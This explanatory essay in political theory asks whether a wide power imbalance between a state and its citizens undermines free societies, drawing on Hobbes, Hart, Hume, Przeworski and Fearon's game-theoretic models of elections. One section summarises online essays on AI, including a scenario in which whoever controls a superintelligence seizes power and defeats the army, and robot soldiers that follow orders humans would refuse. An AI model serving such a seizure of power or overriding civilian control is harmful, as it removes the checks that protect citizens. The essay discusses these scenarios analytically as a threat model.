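# Does a wide power imbalance between a state and its citizens undermine a free society?

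## What exactly is being claimed?

Every state holds more force than any of its citizens, and a free society depends on leaders mostly not using that force to stay in office or silence their critics. One old explanation for this restraint is that rulers have little choice, because they know that citizens who lost their votes or rights could rebel. If that is right, anything that makes rebellion hopeless also removes a reason to respect elections and rights. The worry is about a wide power imbalance, meaning a large gap between the force, information and resources a state can use against its citizens and those they can use against it. A free society here means one with competitive elections, civil liberties and a government bound by law.

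Malawi is a recent example of the restraint that needs explaining. In September 2025 its president, Lazarus Chakwera, lost his bid for re-election to his predecessor, Peter Mutharika, who won 56.8 per cent of the vote to Chakwera's 33, according to Chatham House's *Malawi’s election result provides lessons for Africa* (2025). Chakwera still headed a government with an army and a police force, but he congratulated Mutharika and conceded on national television. He said he did so out of respect for the will of the citizens and for the constitution, according to AP's *Malawi President Chakwera concedes defeat in election* (2025).

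That may be the whole explanation, but a less principled president might have done the same. A gap of almost 24 points is hard to dispute. Mutharika had lost office in 2020 and was now returning by election, so Chakwera could see that defeat need not be final. He also had reason to doubt that the army would keep him in power, because Mutharika had been unable to count on it.

Officials declared Mutharika the winner of Malawi's 2019 election, and protests followed. Judges later annulled the result and ordered a new vote. When police and demonstrators clashed, soldiers protected the demonstrators, according to Africanews' *Malawi president fires army chief who protected protesters* (2020). Mutharika replaced the army's commander in March 2020 but still lost the re-run. Chatham House's *Malawi’s Re-Run Election is Lesson for African Opposition* (2020) credits the army's steadiness with making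 the re-run smooth and mostly peaceful. A president can evidently have legal command of an army without its obedience. Political scientists call it defection when soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out orders, or change sides.

Nothing in the case shows which of these considerations moved Chakwera in 2025, since they all pointed the same way.

### The argument in five steps

Someone who thinks that fear of resistance does much of the work can put the case like this:

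1. Laws rest in the end on force. A government can compel people who refuse to comply.
2. Those in power respect election results partly because the losers of a stolen election could resist.
3. Resistance restrains a ruler only if it has some chance of success, or if putting it down would impose a real cost.
4. A wide enough power imbalance removes both the chance and the cost.
5. Free institutions then last only as long as those in power want them to.

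The claim that laws rest on force is the least controversial of the five. Its usual wording comes from *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) by the German sociologist Max Weber, which defines the state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Weber considered force peculiar to the state, in that other people and institutions may use it only as far as the state permits, but he added that it is neither the state's normal means nor its only one.

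This definition concerns who has the right to use force, not how much force each side has. Citizens can own millions of guns without breaking the monopoly, provided they use them only as the law allows. Every working democracy has such a monopoly, so the monopoly itself cannot be the danger the argument describes. A state without one has its own problems, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* places liberal democracy in a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy. The danger supposedly begins somewhere beyond the monopoly, when the imbalance becomes "wide enough", but the argument gives no threshold.

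Weber also asked why the ruler's own staff obey. Part of his answer is legitimacy, the belief among citizens and officials that a government has the right to be obeyed. He traced that belief to tradition, to a leader's personal charisma, or to the legality of the rules. The rest is pay and social honour, and the fear of losing them. On this account a ruler's force consists largely of other people's obedience, so the imbalance is harder to widen than it looks, because buying tanks does not help a ruler whose crews refuse to drive them.

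The steps about resistance describe what theorists call a credible threat of rebellion. A ruler faces such a threat when he believes, with good reason, that enough people would resist, and do him enough harm, if he set aside elections or rights. This belief restrains him, so the threat can work without anyone rebelling. The political scientist Adam Przeworski has similarly described voting as a way for each side to estimate its chances in a fight without having to fight.

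*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a review of explanations for democracy's rise and survival, sets out both sides of the debate over whether the resistance has to be able to win. Sceptics point out that civilian weapons no longer threaten a modern government. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and Muammar al-Qaddafi still fell only with the help of NATO air power. Defenders reply that a rebellion can deter a ruler even if he would defeat it, so long as the cost of repression is high. That cost is whatever a ruler loses by using force on citizens, whether in money, output, loyalty or risk. The defenders' reply seems right as far as it goes, so the fourth step requires showing both that the state would win and that the imbalance would keep the cost of repression low.

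There is a more serious gap between the second step, which contains the word "partly", and the conclusion, which contains the word "only". If rulers also respect elections because they believe in the constitution, hope to return to office, or could not run the country with officials who thought them usurpers, removing the threat of rebellion leaves those reasons in place. The conclusion follows only if those reasons depend on the threat, or if the same imbalance removes them too.

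Some of the other reasons leaders give up power may well depend on the threat of revolt. A defeated president can hope to return only if the winner will hold another election, and the threat was supposed to guarantee that. Sincere belief in a constitution is harder to explain by that threat. Goldstein and Salib (2026) resist the pessimistic conclusion more broadly in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that forecasts of permanent catastrophe underrate the institutional dynamics that have kept liberal societies (market economies under democratic government) going despite similar predictions of crisis.

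Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is conditional. A ruler with nobody to fear might still hold elections, and might even leave office after losing one. But any assurance citizens had of this would depend on the ruler's character.

### Firepower, information and dependence

Discussions of the state's power over its people often conflate firepower, information, and dependence. Firepower means weapons and people trained to use them. Information means what the state knows about its opponents and their plans, compared with what citizens know about the state and each other. Dependence means how much the government needs its people's cooperation as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, and clerks.

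These do not always occur together. In Malawi the soldiers were far better armed than the protesters, but this did not help the president, because he depended on the soldiers. A secret police with good files can keep a country quiet with few weapons by arresting organisers before a crowd forms. This exploits a coordination problem, in which resistance is worthwhile only if many people join and each is unsure whether the others will. A government funded by oil revenue can do without much of its people's labour and tax, whatever the size of its army. Von Knebel suggests that elites who no longer needed citizens in factories or armies might still provide basic services to keep them from resisting, roughly as Gulf governments do now. He adds that such autocracies could turn out to be the most stable of all.

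*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026), an essay posted on an online forum, makes a similar division. It names three channels through which AI could weaken citizens: cheaper surveillance, production that needs less human labour, and armies of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The essay calls the military channel the most speculative of the three and treats it mainly as a question of how much a government depends on people. It does not predict that a dictator will command a wholly robotic army, since the machines would still need supply chains and maintenance. It warns that a government which needs far fewer people to watch, police and fight has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it.

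Of the three kinds of imbalance, dependence probably matters most to the argument. Modern governments, free and unfree alike, already far outgun their citizens, so firepower alone cannot explain why some of them submit to elections. If tanks clear a square of protesters and the country then stops work, the government still needs people to return to their jobs. Better information weakens this constraint by letting the government act early and selectively. Lower dependence weakens it more directly, because a strike by people whose work the government does not need does it little harm.

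### How strong a claim?

People also slide between claims of very different strength about what the imbalance does.

The strongest claim is that a wide power imbalance makes a free society impossible. One free society that lasted despite such an imbalance would refute this, at least for imbalances no wider than its own. A defender can answer that no state has yet had a wide enough advantage in information and independence as well as in weapons. If so, the historical record can neither refute the claim nor support it.

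A more moderate claim is that the imbalance makes freedom fragile: free institutions could survive for a long time but break more easily under a worse leader or after a disputed vote count. A handful of surviving democracies would not refute this. Testing it would require comparing how often free institutions fail under wider and narrower imbalances, and there is little evidence to draw on. Von Knebel lists small samples, a result of democracy being young, among the limits of his review.

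The most modest claim is that the threat of rebellion is one of several supports for free institutions, and that a wide imbalance removes it. Von Knebel's position is close to this. He sees the greatest danger to democracy in the automation of labour and rising inequality, and gives automated armies and cheaper repression a contributing role. The modest claim is hard to deny outright, but it isn't very informative until someone says how much free institutions depended on the threat of rebellion. It is the only one of these claims that the five steps establish without the extra premise about the other reasons for restraint.

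The five steps are about how democracies survive, which is a separate question from how they arise. Rulers might have granted the vote because they feared revolt, but elections might now survive for other reasons. Or rulers might have granted it for an unrelated reason, such as the need to recruit mass armies, and now keep it because taking it away would be dangerous. Evidence about origins is therefore relevant, but it cannot settle whether a free society needs the threat of revolt today.

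Von Knebel is sceptical on both questions. He thinks it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main cause of the rise of modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This seems a narrow test, because gun ownership measures firepower, and a general strike, or a crowd that soldiers will not shoot at, can frighten a government without guns. On survival, he lists democracy's advantages as economic performance, success in war and better decision-making, and does not include fear of revolt. If that list is complete, the second of the five steps gives at most a minor reason why democracy survives.

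### The recent argument about AI

Two online essays from 2026 make the argument with artificial intelligence in mind. Both are short and support their reasoning with little data, and they make different claims.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) begins with the standard story that gunpowder ended the dominance of the armoured horseman and shifted the advantage to mass armies. It argues that weapons have since become so expensive that, among great powers, only a system its inhabitants widely believe in can afford enough of them. The essay casts doubt on whether this will continue, and claims that states may come to depend less on their citizens' support. They may find that they can produce weapons whether or not they are popular, that robot soldiers follow orders which human soldiers would balk at, and that identifying and destroying dissenters is fairly cheap. The essay also suggests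 that lone hackers and saboteurs might still be able to disrupt large systems even where a government can ignore mass protest, and it closes with questions about what political systems would suit such a world.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) makes a bolder claim. It argues that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, can defeat any opposition, so liberal democracy would continue only "by the grace of" that controller. This is almost exactly the last of the five steps. But the controller need not be the government. In the essay's example, the head of a superintelligence programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the army loses, and Congress has even less recourse. The elected state is then on the weak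 side of the imbalance, together with its citizens.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* allows two ways liberal democracy could survive. AI might advance slowly, with control of each generation spread widely and no new generation able to overpower all the copies of the last. Or the superintelligence might itself refuse orders that violate civil liberties, which would require its makers to build in a commitment that nobody could later change, even to correct mistakes. "Strong default" is therefore a slightly weaker claim than that survival is impossible. The two essays also differ over what is at stake. The *Rifleman* essay is about popular government, whereas in the discussion below *By Strong Default*, its author remarks that the ability to vote matters much less than property rights and individual liberties.

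Readers of both essays objected that superior force does not make ruling so easy. One replied to the superintelligence essay that overwhelming American superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq never produced stable government, and that people inside the controlling organisation could defect or sabotage a seizure of power. Below *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a reader argued that a government can draw almost no power from a modern economy if its people think it illegitimate. Another answered that a government needs nobody's consent if robots guard the mines that supply materials for more robots. The reader who had raised legitimacy replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone. The disagreement depends on whether a government would still need its people for anything and, if not,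 how many of them it would be willing to kill.

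## Do laws and votes really rest on threats?

The readers who argued about robots and mines disagreed over how much a ruler can do by force alone, a question that is centuries old. The argument's first two steps, on laws and on votes, also have a long history in political thought, as do the objections to them.

### Law as a threat

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought this equality put everyone in danger rather than safeguarding liberty. He therefore wanted a sovereign far more powerful than its subjects, strong enough to frighten them all into keeping their agreements. He also denied that subjects could hold a sovereign to conditions, because no judge would stand above the two sides and any dispute would send them back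 to fighting.

But fear was only part of Hobbes's account of obedience. *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* separates two questions in his work: why I ought to behave as a good citizen, and what could induce me to do so if knowing that I ought to is not enough. Fear is his answer to the second. Hobbes thought it indispensable because he believed people knowingly break the law whenever they expect to gain by it.

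In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin defined law in terms of threats. For Austin, a command is a wish expressed by someone able and willing to harm whoever disregards it. To have a duty is to be exposed to that harm, which he called the sanction. Even the smallest chance of the smallest harm is enough to impose a duty, though a feeble one. A law is a command that covers a whole class of acts, and a country's laws come ultimately from a sovereign, a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody.

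This definition makes it hard to see how law could bind a government. If a legal duty is exposure to harm from a superior, a sovereign has no legal duties, because it has no superior. Austin accepted this and classed the rules that restrain a sovereign as "positive morality", which also includes the law of honour and much of international law, and which only public opinion enforces. On this view, only the disapproval of its subjects, and in the last resort their resistance, can keep a sovereign within the constitution. The claim about votes follows naturally from the claim about law, because if every legal restraint is a threat, only the people can make the threat that restrains the government.

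### Hart's gunman

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Austin's theory left no way to distinguish a legal system from a robbery. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he rebuilt the theory from a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money or he will shoot. Hart made the gunman's order general, covering types of conduct and classes of people, and permanent, so that people go on expecting punishment for disobedience. He then supposed that most of the population habitually obeys, and that the person giving orders is supreme at home and independent of foreign powers. The result looks much like criminal law.

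Threats still don't fully explain law, as Hart argued in the later chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. The clerk "was obliged" to hand over the money, but he did not "have an obligation" to. A man who has bribed the police or fled the country still has a legal obligation to report for military service, although he runs no risk of punishment. That would be a contradiction if an obligation were simply a likelihood of punishment. Breaking a rule also justifies the punishment, whereas the clerk's refusal would not justify harming him. Besides, statutes commonly bind the people who enact them, and many laws give people powers instead of orders. Much of election law does this by setting out how someone becomes president, and it would be odd to read that as a threat against anybody.

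Hart explained law by people's acceptance of rules instead of by threats. People who accept a rule use it as a standard for their own conduct and as a ground for criticising others. This explains how law can bind a government that has no superior to threaten it, which Austin's theory could not do. The government is bound if judges, ministers and officers treat the constitution as their standard.

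Force may still be necessary, because Hart was explaining what a legal obligation is, not why people obey. Someone could accept his account and still expect people to stop paying tax if the police stopped enforcing the law. Hart himself accepted that there would be little point in talking about people's legal obligations unless offenders generally faced sanctions. The legal philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma moves closer to Austin. He keeps Hart's kind of account for officials but argues that a law is obligatory for ordinary citizens because it authorises the state to use coercion against those who disobey. Even on this mixed view, officials decide whether an election result takes effect, and the threat of coercion does not constitute their duties.

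### Why people obey

The best-known study of whether threats motivate people to obey the law is *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler. He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. He also asked whether they thought such acts were wrong and whether they felt they ought to obey the law as such. The perceived risk of punishment predicted compliance poorly. Moral disapproval of the offence predicted it much better, and belief in the legitimacy of the authorities also mattered. That belief depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts used fair procedures, and less on whether they got the result they wanted.

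Tyler relied on people's own reports of fairly minor offences, and everyone in the sample lived in a city with working police and courts. He could compare residents who thought the risk of punishment was high with those who thought it was low, but not observe what either group would do if the risk disappeared for everybody.

The difference matters because force can affect people it does not frighten. *When Public Reason Fails Us*, an article on the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of a just society, points out that people with a sense of justice "aren't suckers". They want to treat their fellow citizens fairly only if they can be reasonably sure of fair treatment in return. Even if everyone in a society were like this, they might all act unjustly because they doubted one another. Punishing the few who would cheat can relieve that doubt. A taxpayer may pay from a sense of duty and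 still depend on the tax inspector for assurance that her neighbours are paying too.

The claim that laws rest on force holds up reasonably well if it means that the state can fall back on force when people disobey, but it looks wrong as an explanation of why most people usually obey.

### Who makes the soldiers obey?

Hobbes noticed a further difficulty. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, a speaker considers the suggestion that an army can make people obey the laws and asks, "But what shall force the army?" A ruler can threaten a disobedient regiment with a loyal one, but that doesn't explain why the loyal regiment obeys. At some point there must be people who obey for a reason other than the ruler's power to hurt them. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, Hart also raised the possibility that a state can threaten large numbers of people only if a considerable part of the population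 obeys voluntarily and helps to punish the others.

In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that the governed are always stronger than their governors because there are so many of them, and concluded that government rests "on opinion only". He meant the belief that a government is useful, and beliefs about who has a right to power and property. He considered fear secondary, because a tyrant with no other source of authority could frighten people only with his own physical strength. Hume applied this to despotisms as well. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, through their opinions.

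The French writer Étienne de La Boétie had drawn a more hopeful lesson. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, he argued that if a tyrant's subjects stop supporting him, he will fall without a fight, like a great statue that has lost its base. He thought they keep supporting him out of habit and because of a chain of favours: half a dozen people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more under those.

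La Boétie's advice works only if nearly everyone takes it at once. A single subject who withdraws support is punished by the six thousand, which is the coordination problem again. Hume's remark about the mamluks is harder to dispute, but it is less reassuring than it seems. It shows that a ruler needs the good opinion of his soldiers, but they may be few, well paid and contemptuous of everyone else, so a government can rest on opinion and still be a tyranny.

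Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist, distinguished power from violence in *On Violence* (1970). She defined power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only while they keep doing so. Violence depends on implements such as weapons and doesn't require many people. Governments need both, but their violence depends on their power, because when soldiers and police stop obeying, the weapons often change hands. She argued that violence can destroy power but never create it.

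Arendt wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change that, by removing the human factor altogether. Her claim that violence depends on power therefore rests on the fact that rulers have so far needed people to apply force, as does Hume's point about the mamluks.

### Votes as a count of fighters

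In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem showing that a majority vote is very likely to be right if there are many independent voters and each is more often right than wrong. In the same work, he said he thought societies had adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, because authority had to lie where the force lay, and not because majorities were likely to be right. James Bryce, a British jurist and politician, included a similar idea in his 1921 definition of democracy. He required that qualified voters make up roughly three quarters of the inhabitants, so that the citizens' physical force broadly matched their voting power.

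Both passages appear in Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), which develops them into an account of why people comply with election results. He writes that voting is a way of "flexing muscles". If everyone is equally strong, or equally armed, the count is a forecast of who would win a war. The losers learn from it that they would probably be beaten in a fight, and the winners learn that the losers could put up formidable resistance if the winners took too much or cancelled the next election. Przeworski rejects the more flattering explanation that people obey the result because taking part obliges them to, and says he knows of no evidence for it. Tyler's findings on fair procedure are some evidence for a related idea, although they concern police and courts.

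The political scientist John Londregan and the economist Andrea Vindigni formally modeled the idea in *Voting as a Credible Threat* (2006). The model starts from the premise that wars can begin because each side overrates its own strength, and that an election is a less destructive way to find out which side is stronger.

Suppose two factions dispute something worth 100, and fighting over it would use up resources worth 20 on each side. If each believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war (75 minus 20), and no division of 100 can give them both 55. They then hold a vote, which splits 60 to 40. If votes track fighting strength, the larger faction now expects 40 from a war and the smaller one 20, so both would do better with a settlement that gives the winners 65 and the losers 35. Boasting could not have led them to this settlement, because each side has a reason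 to exaggerate, whereas an honest count is difficult to inflate.

Now suppose that the smaller faction controls a professional army and would win a war nine times out of ten. It expects 70 from fighting, whatever the vote count, so 35 will no longer satisfy it. Przeworski concedes that once war has become professional and technical, the larger side is not necessarily the stronger one, and votes no longer show each side's chances in a violent conflict. This change had arguably begun before Bryce published his definition, three years after a war fought with tanks and aircraft, although the armies in that war still needed millions of men.

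Przeworski thinks that elections are still informative, because they show who would mutiny and against what. Dictatorships lack this information and need secret police to gather it. The point seems sound, but the vote then becomes evidence of how difficult repression would be. A president who has just received 30 per cent of the vote may be confident that his army could beat the opposition, but he and his soldiers have also learned roughly how many people they would have to hold down. The result may also help citizens discover how many others share their discontent, a possibility that the political scientist James Fearon has modelled.

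### Taking turns

Przeworski has another explanation, in which votes need not reveal anything about strength. Imagine that a coin toss decides who governs. The winners take more than half of whatever there is to distribute, and the losers get the rest until the next toss. The coin carries no information about who would win a war, and it gives governments no reason to please anyone. Yet the losers may prefer waiting for another toss to fighting, and the winners may prefer tossing again to provoking a revolt. Peace holds if

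D(winner) > R(winner) and D(loser) > R(loser),

where D is what a side expects from continuing under the rules and R is what it expects from violent conflict. A democracy that meets both conditions is self-enforcing: those who hold power and those who lose elections each do better by keeping the rules than by breaking them.

An invented example shows how a power imbalance can affect whether a government keeps holding elections. Suppose a fair coin toss, standing in for an election, decides who holds office each term. The spoils of each term are worth 1, with 0.7 for the winners and 0.3 for the losers, and both sides value each term at nine tenths of the one before. Carrying on is then worth 5.2 to the present winners and 4.8 to the losers, while keeping all the spoils for ever would be worth 10. If the winners refused to toss again and had an even chance in the fight that followed, with nothing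 for the defeated side, they could expect 5 minus the harm they suffered in fighting, so they would do better to toss the coin. If they were certain to win the fight, they would toss the coin only if the harm from fighting would exceed 4.8.

The hope of returning to office is therefore a real restraint, even when the opposition couldn't win a war, but only if seizing power is risky or expensive. A wide imbalance also gives the losers less reason to rebel when they are sure to be crushed. So an opposition may accept defeat quietly under the same conditions that would most tempt an incumbent to reject it.

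Przeworski asks why parties would hold elections at all if only fear of revolt moderated governments, since they could simply divide the spoils according to their strength. He answers that no agreement can cover every decision a government will have to make. A party with permanent control over the remaining decisions could use it to weaken the others, and would then have no reason to keep to the agreed division. Alternation in office stops any one party from holding that advantage for long. If this is right, elections both reflect a balance of forces and help to preserve it, at least between parties.

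The record of democracies fits this account better than the forecasting one. Przeworski reported in 1999 that a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power) could expect to last about eight years, and that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055. Rich countries tend to have the most professional and technical armies, so votes there should be especially poor forecasts of a war, yet democracy lasted best there. These figures cannot rule out that wealth may protect democracy by making a fight more expensive.

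### When the balance shifts

Rawls distrusted this kind of peace. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called an agreement that people keep only because it suits them a modus vivendi, and compared it to a treaty between two states with opposed interests, each of which will pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. He wanted citizens of different religions and philosophies to support democratic institutions because they thought them just, so that their support would survive a shift in power. He thought such support could develop from a truce if the institutions worked well for long enough to teach people fairness and trust.

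Basu (2021) replies in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that self-interest is a more stable basis for a democratic agreement than Rawls supposed. States that sign a treaty keep power outside it, whereas a governing party gets its power from the democratic agreement itself. Everyone who accepts that agreement also knows that office will change hands. Citizens have a selfish reason to defend the rights of people they dislike, because they may need the same help later. Would-be usurpers will probably not try to seize power if they expect most citizens to reject them.

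This answer works well for elections, but much less well for a change in weapons or surveillance, which alters the balance of power from outside the agreement, much as rearmament does between states. Basu accepts that outside shocks can reduce what people gain from cooperating, and says that democracy can survive them if enough citizens keep upholding it together. But citizens' rejection deters a leader only if he stands to lose something by it. Expectations can also weaken democracy. Good Authority, a political science publication, noted in 2023 that if one party tries to overturn an election, its opponents may conclude that they will never be allowed to win again, which gives them less reason to follow the rules.

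Rawls's alternative does not entirely solve the problem, since citizens with a sense of justice still need assurance that others will follow the rules too. On his account, a free society could survive after its citizens lost the power to threaten rebellion, but only if enough people followed the rules out of conviction, including the soldiers and officials on whom a ruler depends.

The second step therefore holds, but in a weaker form than the first. Fear of the losers is one reason for a government to respect a vote, though the vote no longer shows who would win a fight. The prospect of taking turns in power can also restrain a government, as long as it would still suffer for seizing power. As with law, the threat matters most when ordinary motives fail. A country could lose that threat and keep holding elections for years, and nobody could tell until a leader decided to ignore one.

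## How can a threat that is rarely carried out restrain a ruler?

When a threat of rebellion works, nobody rebels, so it is hard to tell whether the threat had any effect. Political scientists and economists have therefore turned to game theory, which they use to work out what people would do if everyone pursued their own interests and expected others to do the same. Researchers can use these models to test whether the argument about power imbalances is consistent and which quantities it depends on, but not to establish why a particular president conceded.

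### Two parties and a fight

Przeworski first sketched his account of taking turns in office in 1991. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) formalizes it with two parties that can either hold elections or fight. Governing for one term is worth 1 to the party in office. Party R, the party of the rich, wins elections with probability pR and would win a fight with probability qR. Otherwise the party of the poor wins. The winner of a fight governs permanently, but the fight destroys a share α of the value of governing afterwards.

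If R keeps to elections, it can expect pR a term on average. If it fights, it has a chance qR of holding an office now worth only 1 − α, so it can expect (1−α)qR. It therefore keeps to elections if

pR ≥ (1−α)qR.

The poor party makes the same comparison. Its chance at the polls is 1 − pR and its chance in a fight is 1 − qR, so it keeps to elections if 1 − pR ≥ (1−α)(1−qR). Rearranging this gives an upper limit on pR, and the two conditions together are

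(1−α)qR ≤ pR ≤ (1−α)qR + α.

So democracy can last if each party's chance of winning office in an election is close enough to its chance of taking office by force. The table below applies this inequality to invented values.

| R's chance of winning a fight (qR) | Share of value that fighting destroys (α) | R's election chances at which both parties keep to elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
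| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.665 to 0.965 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.285 to 0.985 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0.90 to 0.95 |

The range is always exactly α wide. Military superiority moves it upwards without narrowing it, and the destructiveness of fighting sets its width.

A party that would win half of all elections and 95 per cent of fights will break the rules if a fight destroys 30 per cent of the value of governing. It would have to win about two elections in three to be content with elections. If a fight destroys more than about 47 per cent, the party will keep the rules. Even if it were certain to win a fight, it would keep to elections if fighting destroyed more than half of the value of governing. In this model, superior force therefore ends democracy only when using it destroys little enough of that value. When a fight destroys only 5 per cent, the stronger party will tolerate elections only if it expects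 to win nine out of ten.

In the argument's fourth step, the chance that resistance succeeds and the harm it does to the ruler disappear together. This may well happen, since a one-sided fight is likely to be short and do less damage. But α also includes what the country loses after the fighting ends, through strikes, lost trade and the departure of skilled people, and more tanks do little to reduce those losses.

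Fearon's inequality makes democracy look slightly easier to sustain than it is, because it compares voting with fighting before anyone knows the election result. A party that has just lost must also spend a term out of power. If each term is worth nine tenths as much as the one before, the 0.665 in the table rises to about 0.74.

The inequality also casts doubt on the common view that a democracy will last if every group has a chance of winning power. Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, dispute that view with evidence from La Violencia, a period of political bloodshed in twentieth-century Colombia. By Fearon's calculation, a good chance of winning an election will not satisfy a group that has a much better chance of winning a fight with little loss to itself. A group that would certainly lose a fight may accept almost no chance of winning an election.

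### What elections add

Fearon set out this model to criticise it. He argues that a coin toss could do everything the election does in the model, and would be better because the parties could weight the coin to match their chances of winning a fight. If they disliked risk and could divide the benefits of office, it would be better still for one party to govern permanently and give the other a fixed share, with a fight as the penalty for cheating. Przeworski's reply about decisions that no agreement can cover does not persuade Fearon, who considers elections a "bizarrely elaborate" way to choose a winner at random.

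Any theory that rulers hold elections because they fear revolt faces an objection. If citizens can frighten a ruler into holding elections, they could presumably frighten him into governing well, so it is unclear why they need elections. Fearon answers that without elections, citizens would not know when to rebel.

In his own model, a ruler faces n citizens. Each year the ruler receives revenue v, hands out as much of it as he likes and keeps the rest. Each citizen can then protest, at a personal cost c. If at least k citizens protest, where k is greater than 1, the ruler loses office and another replaces him.

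Suppose that everyone can see what everyone else received. The country may still be a dictatorship, because a citizen who expects the others to stay at home would lose c by protesting and gain nothing. He therefore stays at home too, and the ruler keeps everything. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour. But the same people, facing the same weapons, could be in a different equilibrium, in which everyone protests if the ruler short-changes anyone, and everyone believes that if they once failed to do so, nobody would protest again.

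The ruler must then prefer sharing to stealing. Let v be the yearly revenue and δ the value of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. A ruler who gives out X a year keeps v − X, and that yearly income is worth (v−X)/(1−δ) to him today. If he takes everything, he gets v once and loses office. He will share as long as X is no more than δv. With revenue of 100 and δ at 0.9, citizens can extract up to 90 a year, because the remaining 10 a year is worth as much to the ruler as a single theft of 100.

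Citizens must also be willing to carry out the threat. Someone who receives x a year will protest to protect it if

c ≤ δx/(1−δ),

which allows a cost of up to nine years' benefits when δ is 0.9. If both conditions hold, the ruler shares and nobody ever protests. What restrains him is his belief about what would happen if he stole, and that belief can last for generations without a single demonstration.

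A stronger state could break this equilibrium by raising c, for instance with longer prison sentences, until protesting was worse for citizens than losing the benefits it protected. It could also raise k. If its forces could hold out against the entire population, no protest would remove the ruler and only dictatorship would be left. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because in Fearon's model the ruler loses nothing by repressing a protest that fails.

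A low k, meaning that a small part of society can remove the ruler, isn't necessarily good for freedom either. If the army and the large landowners can remove the ruler together, they can demand a share for themselves and leave everyone else with nothing. Fearon notes that many dictatorships look like this.

### A date that everyone knows

In a country of millions, people know how the government has treated them but not how it has treated everyone else. A ruler can exploit this by cheating one citizen at a time. The others have no reason to protest, and the victim achieves nothing by protesting alone. Since this is true of each citizen, the ruler can cheat them all.

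Fearon proves that if citizens react only to their own treatment in the current year, every equilibrium without protests is a dictatorship. They could avoid this by treating any lone protester as the signal for a general revolt, but only if everyone noticed him. If small protests go unseen, perhaps because the police disperse them before word gets out, dictatorship is again the only equilibrium without protests.

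Elections give citizens a shared signal for when to rebel. Everyone knows when the next one is due, so a ruler who cancels it wrongs everyone at once, and each citizen knows that the others have noticed. If the election goes ahead, those the ruler has cheated vote against him, so the count combines what citizens knew separately. In the equilibrium Fearon describes, citizens rebel only if the ruler cancels an election or refuses to leave after losing one. They can then get as much out of him as they could if they all had full information.

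Elections also let citizens maintain the threat with fewer revolts. Citizens often can't tell a dishonest government from an unlucky one, since both can leave them poor. Without elections, they would have to rebel after some bad years to keep rulers honest, and would sometimes overthrow a ruler who had done nothing wrong. With elections, they can vote a ruler out instead, and he leaves because he expects a revolt if he stays.

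The argument so far doesn't explain why a ruler should leave office with 49 per cent of the vote but stay with 51, since Fearon's equilibrium works under either a unanimity rule or a simple majority rule. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, treat the legal threshold as a focal point, which people settle on because they expect others to do the same. After some election results, either a large or a small protest could be an equilibrium, and the law helps people guess which it will be.

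They find that this is possible only if the count is informative and citizens are not too polarised. People who detest the incumbent will protest whatever the result, and his devoted supporters never will, so in a deeply divided country few people's decisions depend on the count. A leader there may still fall after an election, even one he officially won, but the outcome depends on how many people protest. Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia both left office after protests against fraudulent elections.

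Little and colleagues also assume that protesters are safer in larger numbers. They cite reports that the Syrian government ordered snipers to shoot ten people at each demonstration. Under such an order, a protester's risk of being shot would be one in ten in a crowd of 100 and one in 1,000 in a crowd of 10,000. Larger crowds offer this protection only if there is a limit to how many people the government can or will harm. If it could identify and punish 10,000 people as easily as ten, joining a large crowd would be no safer than joining a small one.

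### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Cancelling an election is an unusually obvious abuse. Most abuses hurt some people and benefit others, who may not regard them as abuses. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that such differences make it harder for citizens to coordinate in defence of their rights. In his model of a ruler and two groups of citizens, the ruler backs down only if both groups challenge him.

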